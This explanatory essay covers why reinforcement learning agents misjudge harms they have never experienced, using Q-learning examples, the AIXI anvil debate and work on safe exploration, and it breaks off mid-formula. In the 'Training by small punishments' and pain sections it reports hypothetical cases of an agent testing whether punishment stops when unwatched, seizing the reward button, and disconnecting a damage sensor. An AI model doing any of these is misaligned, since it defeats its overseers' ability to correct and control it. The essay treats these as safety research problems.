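# Why reinforcement learning agents do not know the cost of harm they have never experienced

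## How an agent learns that something is harmful

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It has produced programs that fly model helicopters and play backgammon, Go and video games. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that score higher. The score is the only thing that marks an outcome as good or bad, so a program that has never received a low score for breaking something has nothing in its training that makes breakage count as bad, even if what breaks is the machine it runs on.

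In reinforcement learning, the *agent* is the system that chooses actions. At any moment the world around it is in some *state*, such as the position of a robot in a building. The agent picks an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single positive or negative number. The *reward function* is the rule that produces this number. A designer may write it by hand, or another program may learn it from human judgements. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. Most training is divided into *episodes*, each running from a starting state to an end, such as a game won or lost. A *reset* then returns everything to the start, even if something went wrong.

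### The Q-learning update

Q-learning is one of the simplest methods of this kind, and it shows exactly where knowledge of harm comes from. In its basic form the agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of a state s and an action a. The entry Q(s,a), or *Q-value*, is the agent's current estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-rated actions afterwards. After each step the agent revises one entry:

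Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry among the actions available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is a second estimate of the quantity that the old entry estimates, and it uses one more step of evidence. The bracket is the second estimate minus the old entry, and the learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets what share of that difference the agent adds to the old entry.

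The formula needs a state, the action taken in it, the reward received and the state that followed. Together these make up one *transition*, and the agent cannot compute an update without one. The lecture notes *Q-Learning* state that each update changes only the Q-value of the sampled pair of state and action. According to the notes, the estimates converge to the true values if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and the agent visits every pair infinitely often. For a dangerous action, the second condition means that the agent is guaranteed to learn how harmful an accident is only if it keeps having that accident.

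### A delivery robot and a flight of stairs

For example, suppose a robot that carries parcels through a building receives a reward of 1 for each delivery and loses 0.02 for each step, with later rewards counted in full (γ = 1). The safe route takes 10 steps and has a value of 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.80. The short route takes 4 steps and passes a flight of stairs, where the robot has a 5% chance of falling on the last step. If it falls, the episode ends without the delivery reward, and the next episode begins with an intact robot at the depot. The short route therefore has a value of 0.95 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.87, so the robot chooses it over the safe route.

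The update rule arrives at this figure as follows. On the last step, a successful delivery yields 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 and a fall yields −0.02. Both end the episode, so the term for the next state is zero. The entry for that step therefore settles around 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × (−0.02) = 0.93. At that value, with α = 0.1, each delivery raises the entry by 0.005 and each fall lowers it by 0.095, so nineteen deliveries offset one fall, which is the ratio in which they occur. The three earlier steps subtract 0.06, bringing the value of the whole route to 0.87. The robot has fallen many times, and its estimate is correct for its reward function, which penalizes a fall only through the lost delivery reward.

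To reverse the robot's choice, the designer has to penalize falls. A penalty of F lowers the value of the short route to 0.87 − 0.05F, which is below 0.80 only when F exceeds 1.4. Suppose the actual harm from a fall is 50 in the same units, counting repairs and the risk to anyone on the landing below. The short route is worth 0.87 − 2.5 = −1.63. Without a penalty, the robot overestimates the route's value by 2.5 per trip, and further training will not correct the error because each new fall gives the same reward as the earlier ones.

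### Stairs behind a fence

A more careful designer writes the full penalty of 50 for a fall into the reward function, but fences off the stairs throughout training to protect the hardware. The agent never falls, so the penalty never enters an update. The agent's estimate of how bad a fall is must then come from something other than evidence about falls, and what that is depends on how the fence works.

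While a gate closes the short route, that route's Q-value stays at whatever number the programmer entered before training began. If that number was 0, the robot will keep to the safe route after the gate opens, because the safe route's value of 0.80 is higher. It would avoid a harmless ramp for the same reason, so its choice does not show caution. If the initial number was 1, the robot heads for the stairs at the first opportunity. High starting values can be deliberate, since many algorithms raise the value of unfamiliar actions so that the agent will try them. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes R-max as adding a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to any transition that the agent does not yet know well. Under such a rule, the robot will head for the stairs because it has never used them.

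A railing lets the robot use the short route without ever falling, so its estimate converges to 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, higher than the 0.87 of the robot that fell once in twenty trips. Once the railing is removed, the robot that trained with it overestimates the dangerous route the most, even though its training was the safest.

Few modern agents use a table. A video game screen has far too many possible states to list, so a neural network computes the Q-value from features of the state, and an update in one state also shifts the estimates for similar states. This is *generalisation*, and it can set a value for the stairs before the robot has ever visited them, though that value may not reflect the harm of falling. The estimate depends on what happened in the similar states. If short corridors elsewhere in the building yielded 0.92, the network may well put the stairs close to 0.92. If the robot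 has been penalised for driving off a kerb, the estimate for the stairs might drop below 0.80 without a single fall there. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda for learning reward functions from human feedback, warns that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only for inputs like those in their training data. It adds that common networks extrapolate linearly far from that data, so an estimated reward can approach plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs.

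### Three gaps

The robot's ignorance can thus have different causes, and they call for different remedies.

- **The reward gap.** The reward omits the harm. The robot falls often and learns from every fall, but no fall carries the real cost. More experience leaves the error where it is, and only a change to what the agent optimises can remove it.
- **The data gap.** The harm never occurs in the training data. The reward function may be perfect, with the charge of 50 in its proper place, and still have no influence on the estimate.
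- **The survival gap.** The harm ends the learner. The fall happens and the charge may even arrive, but the robot is in pieces and there is no later trip on which a corrected estimate could change its choice.

The gaps can occur together. Suppose a robot's reward does not account for falls, the robot trains behind a railing that prevents them, and a real fall would destroy it. This robot has all of the gaps, and closing one would leave the others open.

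The influential paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) draws a similar distinction. It lists five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, two of which concern harm that an agent does not know about. One is "negative side effects", which are changes to the world that the task did not require and the reward function does not cover. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer could add a penalty for the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. The paper classes this problem, the reward gap, as a fault in the objective that leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. One of its suggestions is a general penalty for changing the environment,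 the idea behind later work on impact penalties.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes the problem of "safe exploration", where the objective is correct but the agent has too little data to act on it well. An agent has to try actions whose results it does not yet understand, and in the physical world a bad choice may destroy the agent or leave it stuck. For example, a cleaning robot may experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Safe exploration covers both the data gap and the survival gap, and by 2016 it already had a sizable literature, including the paper by Moldovan and Abbeel. It is still useful to distinguish the two gaps, because an agent can close the data gap by having the accident once, provided that it survives and the damage is acceptable, but it cannot close the survival gap this way.

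### What a reset hides

Three further terms describe lasting harm. A change is *irreversible* if the earlier state can no longer be reached. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach. Nothing is broken, but the arm can make no further progress by itself. A *trap* is a set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which its reward is permanently lower. Many irreversible changes are not traps. Baking bread, for example, cannot be undone but need not reduce later reward. A *catastrophe* is an outcome too harmful to accept even once for the sake of learning. It need not be a trap for the agent, since a robot that injures a bystander may go on making deliveries undamaged.

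An environment is *ergodic* if every state can be reached from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel put this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They observed that researchers who propose exploration algorithms tend to present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that a learner's prospects are poor when its environment may contain traps, and likewise finds that much of the field avoids the problem by assuming it does not arise.

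Resets make an environment artificially ergodic. In the example above, the end of the episode returns the agent from the bottom of the stairs to the depot. Leike (2016) illustrated the effect of resets in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, with Atari games, then the standard test for learning agents. An agent that loses a game can play the same game again, so it has no strong incentive to explore carefully. A robot that drives off a cliff may suffer fatal damage and then cannot learn from the mistake. Leike concluded that an agent must avoid some mistakes without any training examples, whereas the algorithms of the day learned about bad states only by visiting them. In their 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues repeated the requirement that agents learn about unsafe states without visiting them. Simulation has no unacceptable outcomes because the experimenter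 can always restart the program, but a real personal assistant can send an email that it should never have written, and a cooking robot can use a poisonous ingredient.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) show in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* how scoring one trip at a time distorts the comparison. Their delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route of 10 steps leads through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot, and a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely end up destroyed and earn nothing more. (They call rewards "ergodic", in a related statistical sense, when the average over one endless run equals the average over many separate runs.) The same arithmetic applies to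 the stairs. If a fall destroys the robot, it makes 20 trips on average, including the fatal one, and collects 20 × 0.87 = 17.4 in its lifetime. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 22nd delivery. The figure of 0.87 per trip is correct only if there is always a robot for the next trip.

Outside simulation, resets also take human effort, because somebody has to pick the robot up. *Leave no Trace* (2017) described a full reset after every episode as standard practice but often impractical in the real world, and proposed that the agent learn a second policy that returns it to the start. This works as long as the agent can get back. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested what happens as returning becomes harder. They built simulated tasks that can be adjusted from fully reversible to maximally irreversible without blocking the best path to the goal. In one task,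 a robot arm repositions objects on a table while the goals move closer to the edge. The share of test runs that ended in an unrecoverable state rose from 10% to 95% without resets and stayed at zero with them.

Part of this contrast is true by definition, since a reset gets the agent out of any trap. The control condition is stronger evidence. Shaik and Venkataraman added a shelf just below the table edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended in an unrecoverable state. The damage therefore came from the lack of a way back, not from a harder task. In a navigation task, methods designed to work without resets, including *Leave no Trace*, got permanently stuck in nearly every run at the most irreversible setting.

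If the chance of entering a trap at each step is ε, the chance of still being free after t steps is (1 − ε)^t, which approaches zero as t grows for any fixed ε above zero. For a robot with a 5% risk per trip, the chance of survival falls below one half after 14 trips and to about 0.6% after 100. The argument depends on the risk staying above some minimum. One method in the benchmark, which plans with a learned model of the environment, got stuck while exploring but eventually found a fast path across the hazard and avoided the trap completely. Learning can reduce the risk to zero, but here it did so only after exploration that a single physical robot might not have survived.

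### Where else the knowledge could come from

An agent using Q-learning with a table does not know the cost of harm it has never experienced, because of the way the update works. For reinforcement learning agents in general, this is a hypothesis. The robot that fell once in twenty trips shows that experience is not sufficient for knowing the cost. An agent that selectively avoided a harm absent from all its training, refusing the stairs but using the harmless ramp, would be evidence that experience is not necessary either. Humans avoid many fatal situations they have never been in, which Leike credits to natural reflexes and training by society. Amodei and colleagues ask whether somebody who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and point out that it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer.

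An agent's knowledge of harm can come from the assumptions it starts with. A designer who knows that drops are dangerous can give every edge a very low initial value, and the robot will then stay away from stairs it has never seen. Moldovan and Abbeel take a more general approach, in which the agent starts with a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work. Facts about different states are correlated in this distribution, so an observation in one place changes the agent's beliefs about another. They consider this ability to learn about an action before trying it to be critical for safety. The agent then explores only in ways that leave it able to return home with a probability chosen by the user. These methods depend on the quality of the starting assumptions. Leike proves that a badly chosen starting distribution can make even AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal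 learner, misbehave drastically.

Generalisation can also help the agent if the designer controls it. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a few states known to be safe and assumes that safety varies in a regular way from one state to the next. It uses measurements from the states it has visited to infer which neighbouring states are safe, and expands its exploration only to those. The assumption is reasonable on a hillside that gradually gets steeper, but less reasonable at the top of a staircase, where measurements of the level floor don't reveal the drop ahead.

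An agent could also learn about harm from text and advice. Leike and colleagues note that existing human prose and video contain a lot of information about what people want. They also propose that users give feedback on outcomes before they occur. An agent that plans with a model of its environment could then find a fall in its plan, check the estimated reward, and choose another route without ever falling. This requires a reward estimate that is accurate for states the agent has never visited, which was also the problem for the agent behind the fence. To judge an accident, users would also need a description they can understand, and Leike and colleagues expect that generated videos of unvisited states might miss important details or make no sense to a human viewer. They suggest that more abstract feedback in ordinary language may be more feasible, and they compare it to how people learn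 about bad outcomes from stories and imagination.

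## An ideal learner that drops an anvil on its own head

The delivery robot had poor starting assumptions and could not generalise reliably from one place to another. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's 2000 model of an ideal learner, has neither weakness. Its starting assumptions cover every environment that a computer program can describe, and it draws the correct probabilistic conclusion from each observation. No computer can run it, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. Researchers use it to find out which failures remain when data and computing power are not the obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, argued that self-destruction is one of them. In his example, AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

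### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, AIXI outputs an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. The *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far. In this theory, an environment is a program that takes the history and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible next percept.

AIXI begins by giving every environment ν a weight:

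w(ν) = 2^−K(ν)

K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments start with more weight. AIXI's prediction, ξ, is the weighted sum of all the environments' predictions. After each percept, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave the percept, then divides by the probability ξ gave it. This raises the weight of environments that predicted the percept better than ξ did and lowers the weight of those that predicted it worse.

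To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead to some final step m. For each possible action it averages over the percepts that might follow, then considers the best next action after each of those percepts, and so on:

a(t) = argmax Σ … max Σ [ r(t) + … + r(m) ] · ξ(percepts t to m, given the history and the actions)

Each sum is over the possible percepts at one step, and each maximum is over the possible actions. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and calculates again.

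For example, suppose that only two programs remain plausible for a machine with two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 under program A, which is 10 bits long, and always gives a reward of 1 under program B, which is 12 bits long. Program A starts with four times the weight of B. Each reward from the left button halves A's weight relative to B's, so after three rewards in a row B is twice as likely as A, and the left button has an expected reward of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.83.

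Now suppose that the right button always gives a reward of 0.9. With one press left, AIXI presses it. With 100 presses left, AIXI tries the left button again. If B is true, AIXI gains an extra 0.1 on every remaining press. If A is true, a missing reward will reveal it after two presses on average, by which time AIXI will have lost about 0.8. The experiment is worthwhile because a bad result loses little reward and AIXI can then go back to the right button. It may not be able to recover from dropping an anvil on its own head.

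### Why its own hardware is missing

AIXI considers only environments that a program can compute. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of these environments contains it. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l that run for at most t steps. AIXItl itself takes roughly t × 2^l steps, so it is also too big to be one of its own hypotheses.

The rule for choosing actions also leaves out the hardware. It assumes that AIXI will find the best action at every later step and send it to the environment. A blow to the computer could make this false, but nothing in the formula represents the computer. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is running his brain. They call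 AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

AIXI can still represent anvils, robots and circuit boards, since all of them can appear in an environment program. It can also represent a close substitute for its own death. A commenter on Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) described programs in which, after some event, the environment ignores all further actions. If the reward also stays at zero from then on, AIXI has a strong reason to avoid the event, even if it has no concept of itself. The dispute is therefore largely about how much weight AIXI would give to such a program before the anvil falls.

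Bensinger thinks an AIXI that has spent its whole existence in a laboratory would probably predict more views of the laboratory after the anvil falls. If it had noticed that its camera lens sometimes gets gritty, it might predict a clearer view once the camera is gone. He thinks adding internal sensors would not help. Even if AIXI learned to perfectly predict the output of a scanner that reported the state of every transistor, the formula would still assume that AIXI's future actions follow from an intact memory.

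### Training by small punishments

In the dialogue, Rob presents Yudkowsky's arguments and some of Bensinger's own. Xia is a fictional defender of AIXI, and Bensinger warns that her opinions are not necessarily those of Hutter or other AIXI researchers.

Xia proposes training AIXI with pain. A person with a reward button and a punishment button watches it. When AIXI starts to lift the anvil, the person lowers its reward a little, and when it moves away from the rim of a volcano, the person raises it. AIXI then avoids anvils because it predicts less reward for lifting them, without needing to understand what an anvil would do to it. Xia adds that AIXI is extremely good at generalising, so it should recognise a ninth deadly thing after experiencing eight that hurt more as it came closer.

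Rob points out that some dangers give no warning. A trainer can keep AIXI away from every cliff if its job is to cure cancer, but to rescue mountain climbers it has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal and the training must single out exactly the right ones.

He then makes three objections to the idea that AIXI would generalise from its punishments. The first is that AIXI would learn what its programmers think is deadly rather than what is deadly. If a threat is exotic enough, AIXI may correctly predict that nobody will notice the danger and press the button to punish it. This is the same reward gap as before, except that a person's judgement replaces the written reward function.

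His second objection is that AIXI would learn to fear small, passing punishments but not a permanent loss of reward. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and would earn 0.6 per step, or 600 in total, by staying away from the cliff. It assigns probability p to there being a reward of 1,000 at the bottom. If there is no such reward, it expects a punishment of 5, similar to those it received near the edge, and then its normal 600. The expected value of jumping is 1,000p + 595(1 − p), which exceeds 600 when p is above about 1.2%. An agent that expected to be destroyed if there was no reward would value the jump at 1,000p, so it would jump only if p was above 60%.

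Xia suggests punishments that grow towards infinity at the edge. Rob replies that infinite punishments would let very improbable hypotheses determine all of AIXI's decisions. They consider a large but finite punishment instead, about equal to all the reward AIXI could still collect. If AIXI expects to lose 1,000 instead of 5, the jump is worth 1,000p − 400(1 − p), and p must exceed about 71%.

With this repair, avoiding the punishment could dominate everything AIXI does. Suppose rescuing a climber earns 8 and AIXI sees a 1% chance of the punishment. The expected loss is 10, so it leaves the climber on the mountain. The real loss from destruction is only the remaining 600, and a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of 6, so the rescue would be worthwhile. The trainer must also make AIXI, an excellent predictor, expect a punishment that will never arrive, since nobody can punish a destroyed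 agent.

The third objection is that AIXI would learn that punishment depends on supervision. It can see a hand move towards the punishment button just before each punishment, so it would suspect, correctly, that the punishments stop when the hand is gone. It would have reason to test this at the first opportunity, and if it approached the edge alone, it would not be punished. Rob adds that, given enough data about the people who press the buttons, AIXI would also work out that it could get the most reward by seizing the reward button.

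### Whether death is a simple hypothesis

The speakers also discuss changing AIXI's hypotheses directly. Xia would delete every program in which reward continues after a reliable sign of imminent death. Rob answers that somebody would have to list in advance all the camera images that can precede a fatal accident. Xia then proposes a new output symbol, DEATH, which only more DEATH can follow. Rob agrees this is easy to define but doubts AIXI would ever expect the symbol, because a program that reproduces the past and then outputs DEATH forever is longer than at least one program that reproduces the past and simply continues.

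If the program with DEATH is 10 bits longer, it starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The two programs make the same predictions about everything before the anvil falls, so no earlier observation can change this ratio. Even an ideal learner can therefore have unlimited experience of the world and still have no evidence on the one question where the programs' predictions differ.

Xia objects that a learner that sees 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will predict 2 and then zeros, so an endless null output can sometimes be the simplest continuation. Rob replies that AIXI's experience before the cliff will be a complicated mixture of good and bad moments rather than a countdown. Every punishment in that experience will have eventually ended.

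One of Bensinger's commenters argued for the opposite conclusion. A program that contains the laws of physics already describes what an anvil does to a computer. To predict that AIXI's experiences will continue after the anvil falls, the program needs an exception for the computer running AIXI, which makes the program longer. Another commenter answered that every program to which AIXI gives substantial weight must already single out this computer, because it has to connect the computer to AIXI's inputs and actions. Nobody in the exchange calculated the programs' lengths, so it does not settle which is shorter.

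The answer also depends on the programming language. Choosing a language formally means choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For measuring complexity and predicting sequences, changing the machine provably alters the bounds by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that no such theorem is known for AIXI. An unlucky or adversarial choice of machine can produce the kind of bad starting distribution Leike warned about. A constant matters little when later data can outweigh it, but here AIXI never receives the relevant data. A designer could choose a language in which "reward ends when this computer breaks" is a very short program. AIXI would then be cautious from the start, but its caution would come from the designer's knowledge of computers and anvils.

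The claim that AIXI is optimal does not rule out its dropping the anvil either. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. That includes a policy of dropping anvils on oneself, because some environments in the class reward it.

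### Hutter's reply and the question of pain

Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. According to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed it with him, he thinks AIXI would form a model of itself by watching its own actions through a camera, much as people see their own hand holding a pen. The model would cover its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its action bits. This exception matters because an anvil could destroy that part. Hutter has also argued that humans long believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly managed to stay alive anyway.

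An obvious response to the historical argument is that pain gave people a strong reason to protect their bodies, whatever they believed about souls. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly. Defenders of AIXI answer that engineers can give it an equivalent by adding sensors that lower the reward whenever something damages the robot's body. Nobody has to tell AIXI which objects are part of its body. It can receive the signal long before it can interpret what the signal means, and learn to avoid the causes.

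A built-in sensor is better than Xia's button because AIXI could not expect to escape punishment when nobody was watching. But Rob's first two objections remain, because the sensor detects only the kinds of damage its designers anticipated, and its signal is still a temporary punishment. A capable enough planner might also find a way around the sensor, for example by disconnecting it before picking up the anvil.

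Another of Bensinger's commenters argued that pain does not have to work perfectly. It keeps most people from doing suicidally stupid things, and a similar success rate might be acceptable for AIXI. Bensinger replied that the cause of an error matters as well as its frequency. Some errors come from too little data, and others from a bias in the agent's starting assumptions, or prior. AIXI is supposed to make only the errors that come from too little data. If it misjudges the anvil because of its prior, it may never be able to correct the error.

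### Learning from harmless tampering

A more technical reply changes how AIXI behaves *off-policy*, meaning after histories that contain actions it would not have chosen. For example, engineers might hold a magnet near its circuits, so that the formula selects the left arm but the robot raises the right one. The original formula does not specify what AIXI should conclude from this, because it determines AIXI's behaviour only for histories that AIXI could have produced itself.

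The obvious extension of the formula accepts the recorded actions as given and continues optimally from there. AIXI is then like someone who takes over a video game from a friend who has been playing badly. The friend's poor moves are not evidence about the rules of the game. Likewise, AIXI would treat the raised right arm as a poor move and learn nothing about how magnets affect its circuits.

The alternative is to ignore the recorded actions. AIXI uses its percepts to recalculate what it would have done at each past step, and treats the results as its real choices. If the calculation gives "left arm" but the camera shows the right arm going up, AIXI has to attribute the mismatch to the world. It then gives more weight to programs in which physical interference with a certain computer changes the robot's movements. Xia proposed something similar, a long series of barely safe hardware changes,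 including a magnet that slows the right arm. If AIXI recalculates its past actions, such experiments can teach it that interference follows physical laws, and that an anvil would probably cause permanent interference. AIXI could learn this without representing the computer as itself.

A theorem supports part of this argument. Let μ be an environment and f a rule that replaces some of the agent's chosen actions with others. In one case, the redefined AIXI acts in μ while f interferes with its actions. In the other, ordinary AIXI acts without interference in a larger environment, μ_f, which has the interference built in. The theorem states that any given sequence of percepts is equally probable in both cases, so the expected reward is the same:

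V(redefined AIXI with interference f, in μ) = V(ordinary AIXI, in μ_f)

If f is computable, the redefined agent therefore handles interference as well as AIXI handles any other feature of its environment.

The theorem does not prove that AIXI avoids the anvil. The step from a harmless magnet to a fatal anvil rests on an informal argument about which programs are simple. That argument assumes that a very good approximation of AIXI is already running on physical hardware, and that engineers do the tampering before giving it powerful tools. The value could also be equal in the two cases but low, because ordinary AIXI could still walk into a trap in μ_f. Real approximations sometimes choose badly even without interference. Such a system might classify its own past mistakes as interference and seek more computing power to reduce them, but there is no proof either way.

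### Death as missing probability

The debate so far treats death as something that AIXI's hypotheses leave out or make improbable. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found that AIXI's mathematics already contains a representation of death. AIXI's environments include programs that may stop producing output. The theory cannot simply exclude these programs, because no general procedure can identify all of them (the halting problem). The probabilities of the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1, which makes them a *semimeasure*. In an ordinary probability measure, they always add up to 1.

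Martin and colleagues interpret the missing amount as the probability of death:

L = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, action)

The sum covers every possible next percept e. If an environment assigns probabilities of 0.90 and 0.07 to two percepts and zero to all others, L is 0.03, which is the probability that no percept arrives. If none arrives, AIXI has no further input from which to choose an action, so the interaction ends.

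They prove that for an agent which maximises expected reward, this is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0 for ever. The missing 3% adds nothing to the calculated value, and neither would a permanent state with a probability of 3% and a reward of 0. The agent thus behaves as though death had a reward of 0, even though nobody entered that number. The equivalence also means that the halting programs Xia wanted to add are already among AIXI's hypotheses, although Rob's argument that they start with too little weight still applies.

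Setting the value of death at 0 has a strange consequence. Consider an agent that already knows its environment, so that learning plays no part. It can continue for 10 steps with a reward of 0.6 each, or take an action that certainly kills it. Now subtract 1 from every reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed number of steps, this lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and changes no decision. Here it reverses the choice:

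| Rewards | Continue for 10 steps | Die now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from 0 to 1 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0 | Continue |
| Shifted, from −1 to 0 | 10 × (−0.4) = −4 | 0 | Die |
| Shifted, with an explicit death state worth −1 per step | −4 | −10 | Continue |

Martin and colleagues prove the general versions. With non-negative rewards, the agent avoids certain immediate death whenever some other action has a value above 0. With negative rewards, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. A designer can prevent this reversal by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward, as in the last row. They also tentatively suggest using the effect as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, but acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

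The effect is not limited to ideal agents. The delivery robot loses 0.02 per step, and a fall ends its episode. If it is more than 51 steps from completing a delivery, continuing is worth less than −0.02, so falling down stairs one step away is the better option. Designers have to be careful when they use punishment to teach self-preservation, because an agent that expects its future punishments to outweigh its rewards has a reason to drop the anvil if death ends both.

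### Why survival looks like safety

An agent that has to learn about its environment also faces the problem that it can only observe histories in which it survived. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment μ with a safe counterpart, μ_norm, which keeps the relative probabilities of all percepts but scales them up to a total of 1, so that the agent never dies. Each time the agent survives a step, AIXI multiplies the weight of μ relative to μ_norm by 1 − L, where L is the probability of death that μ assigned to that step. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for μ over μ_norm, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

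Suppose the real risk is 5% per step and AIXI initially considers the two environments equally likely, so its estimate of the risk starts at 2.5%. After it survives t steps, the weight of the risky environment relative to the safe one is 0.95^t, which is also the delivery robot's chance of surviving t trips at the same risk. The few AIXI agents that survive 100 steps estimate their risk of dying on the next step at about 0.03%, although it is still 5%.

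AIXI's reasoning is sound, because long survival is evidence of safety, and an agent in the safe environment would be right to become confident. But an agent in the risky environment draws the same conclusion from the same experience. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the actions it actually takes, whatever the true risk. At a constant risk of 5%, no agent survives for ever to reach that limit, but its confidence grows from the first step.

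The result does not extend to actions that the agent never takes. In another example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so the risky and safe environments predict the same percepts and their relative weights stay the same. It becomes certain that it will live for ever, but not that it is immortal, because it may still expect a jump to kill it. Similarly, an AIXI that starts out cautious about the anvil can remain cautious indefinitely. If it starts with too little fear, living safely will not correct that, and surviving several risky experiments will make it bolder. An agent that insists on trying everything fares even worse, because thorough exploration eventually destroys it in an environment with traps.

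### Putting the agent inside its world

Another approach is to give up the separation between agent and environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world and predicts only percepts. Joint AIXI assumes that one process generates the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so in principle it explains its own actions by the same laws as everything else.

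This change can make learning harder. Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's prediction system never reliably learns this rule. The total probability it assigns to the correct percepts tends to zero, while for ordinary AIXI it stays above a fixed positive number. These sequences are not computable, and the proof assumes that an adversary selects them. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

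A standard correction called *normalisation* removes the failure in deterministic environments. It scales up the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, and the system then learns to predict the percepts correctly even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to environments with chance events, but the question is open. But normalisation also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death, so a normalised joint AIXI would need another way to represent the end of its experience.

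*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats joint AIXI as an illustration of failure, not as a good design for an agent inside its world. It adds that joint AIXI probably belongs to a harder class of computation than the processes in its mixture, so the mixture may not contain a correct description of joint AIXI interacting with an environment. This is a version of the original problem that AIXI could not be one of its own hypotheses.

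Other designs avoid that mismatch. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter describe this agent as uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and as planning only one step ahead using its estimates of later value. Reflective AIXI goes further by letting the environment programs consult an *oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about other programs with access to the same device. The agent and its possible environments then belong to the same class of computation, so an environment can contain the agent. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would reason about changes to that power, including losing it if an anvil fell on its hardware.

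## A trained network that keeps falling off the same hill

AIXI consults its complete history at every step, so it keeps whatever it has learned from an accident. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee et al., 2025) proves that exact Bayesian inference, which AIXI uses, can adapt to new data without forgetting. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Training adjusts one shared set of numerical weights, so a change that improves one estimate can spoil another that was already right. Researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting* when new training wipes out an earlier ability, such as the ability to avoid an accident.

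In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Kumar and colleagues studied agents that lose this ability. Their agent falls off a hill, loses reward, returns through a reset and learns to stay away from the edge. Later it falls again. The reward gap, the data gap and the survival gap cannot explain this, because the reward reflects the harm, the harm occurs in training and the agent survives it. Lipton and colleagues named the pattern the "Sisyphean curse", after the king in Greek myth who has to roll the same boulder up a hill forever.

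### Adventure Seeker

The hill is a very small game called Adventure Seeker. The state is a single number s between 0 and 1, the player's position on a slope that rises to the right. Each episode starts at a random position between 0.25 and 0.75. On every turn the player moves left (a = −1) or right (a = +1), and the new position is

s′ = s + 0.01a + noise

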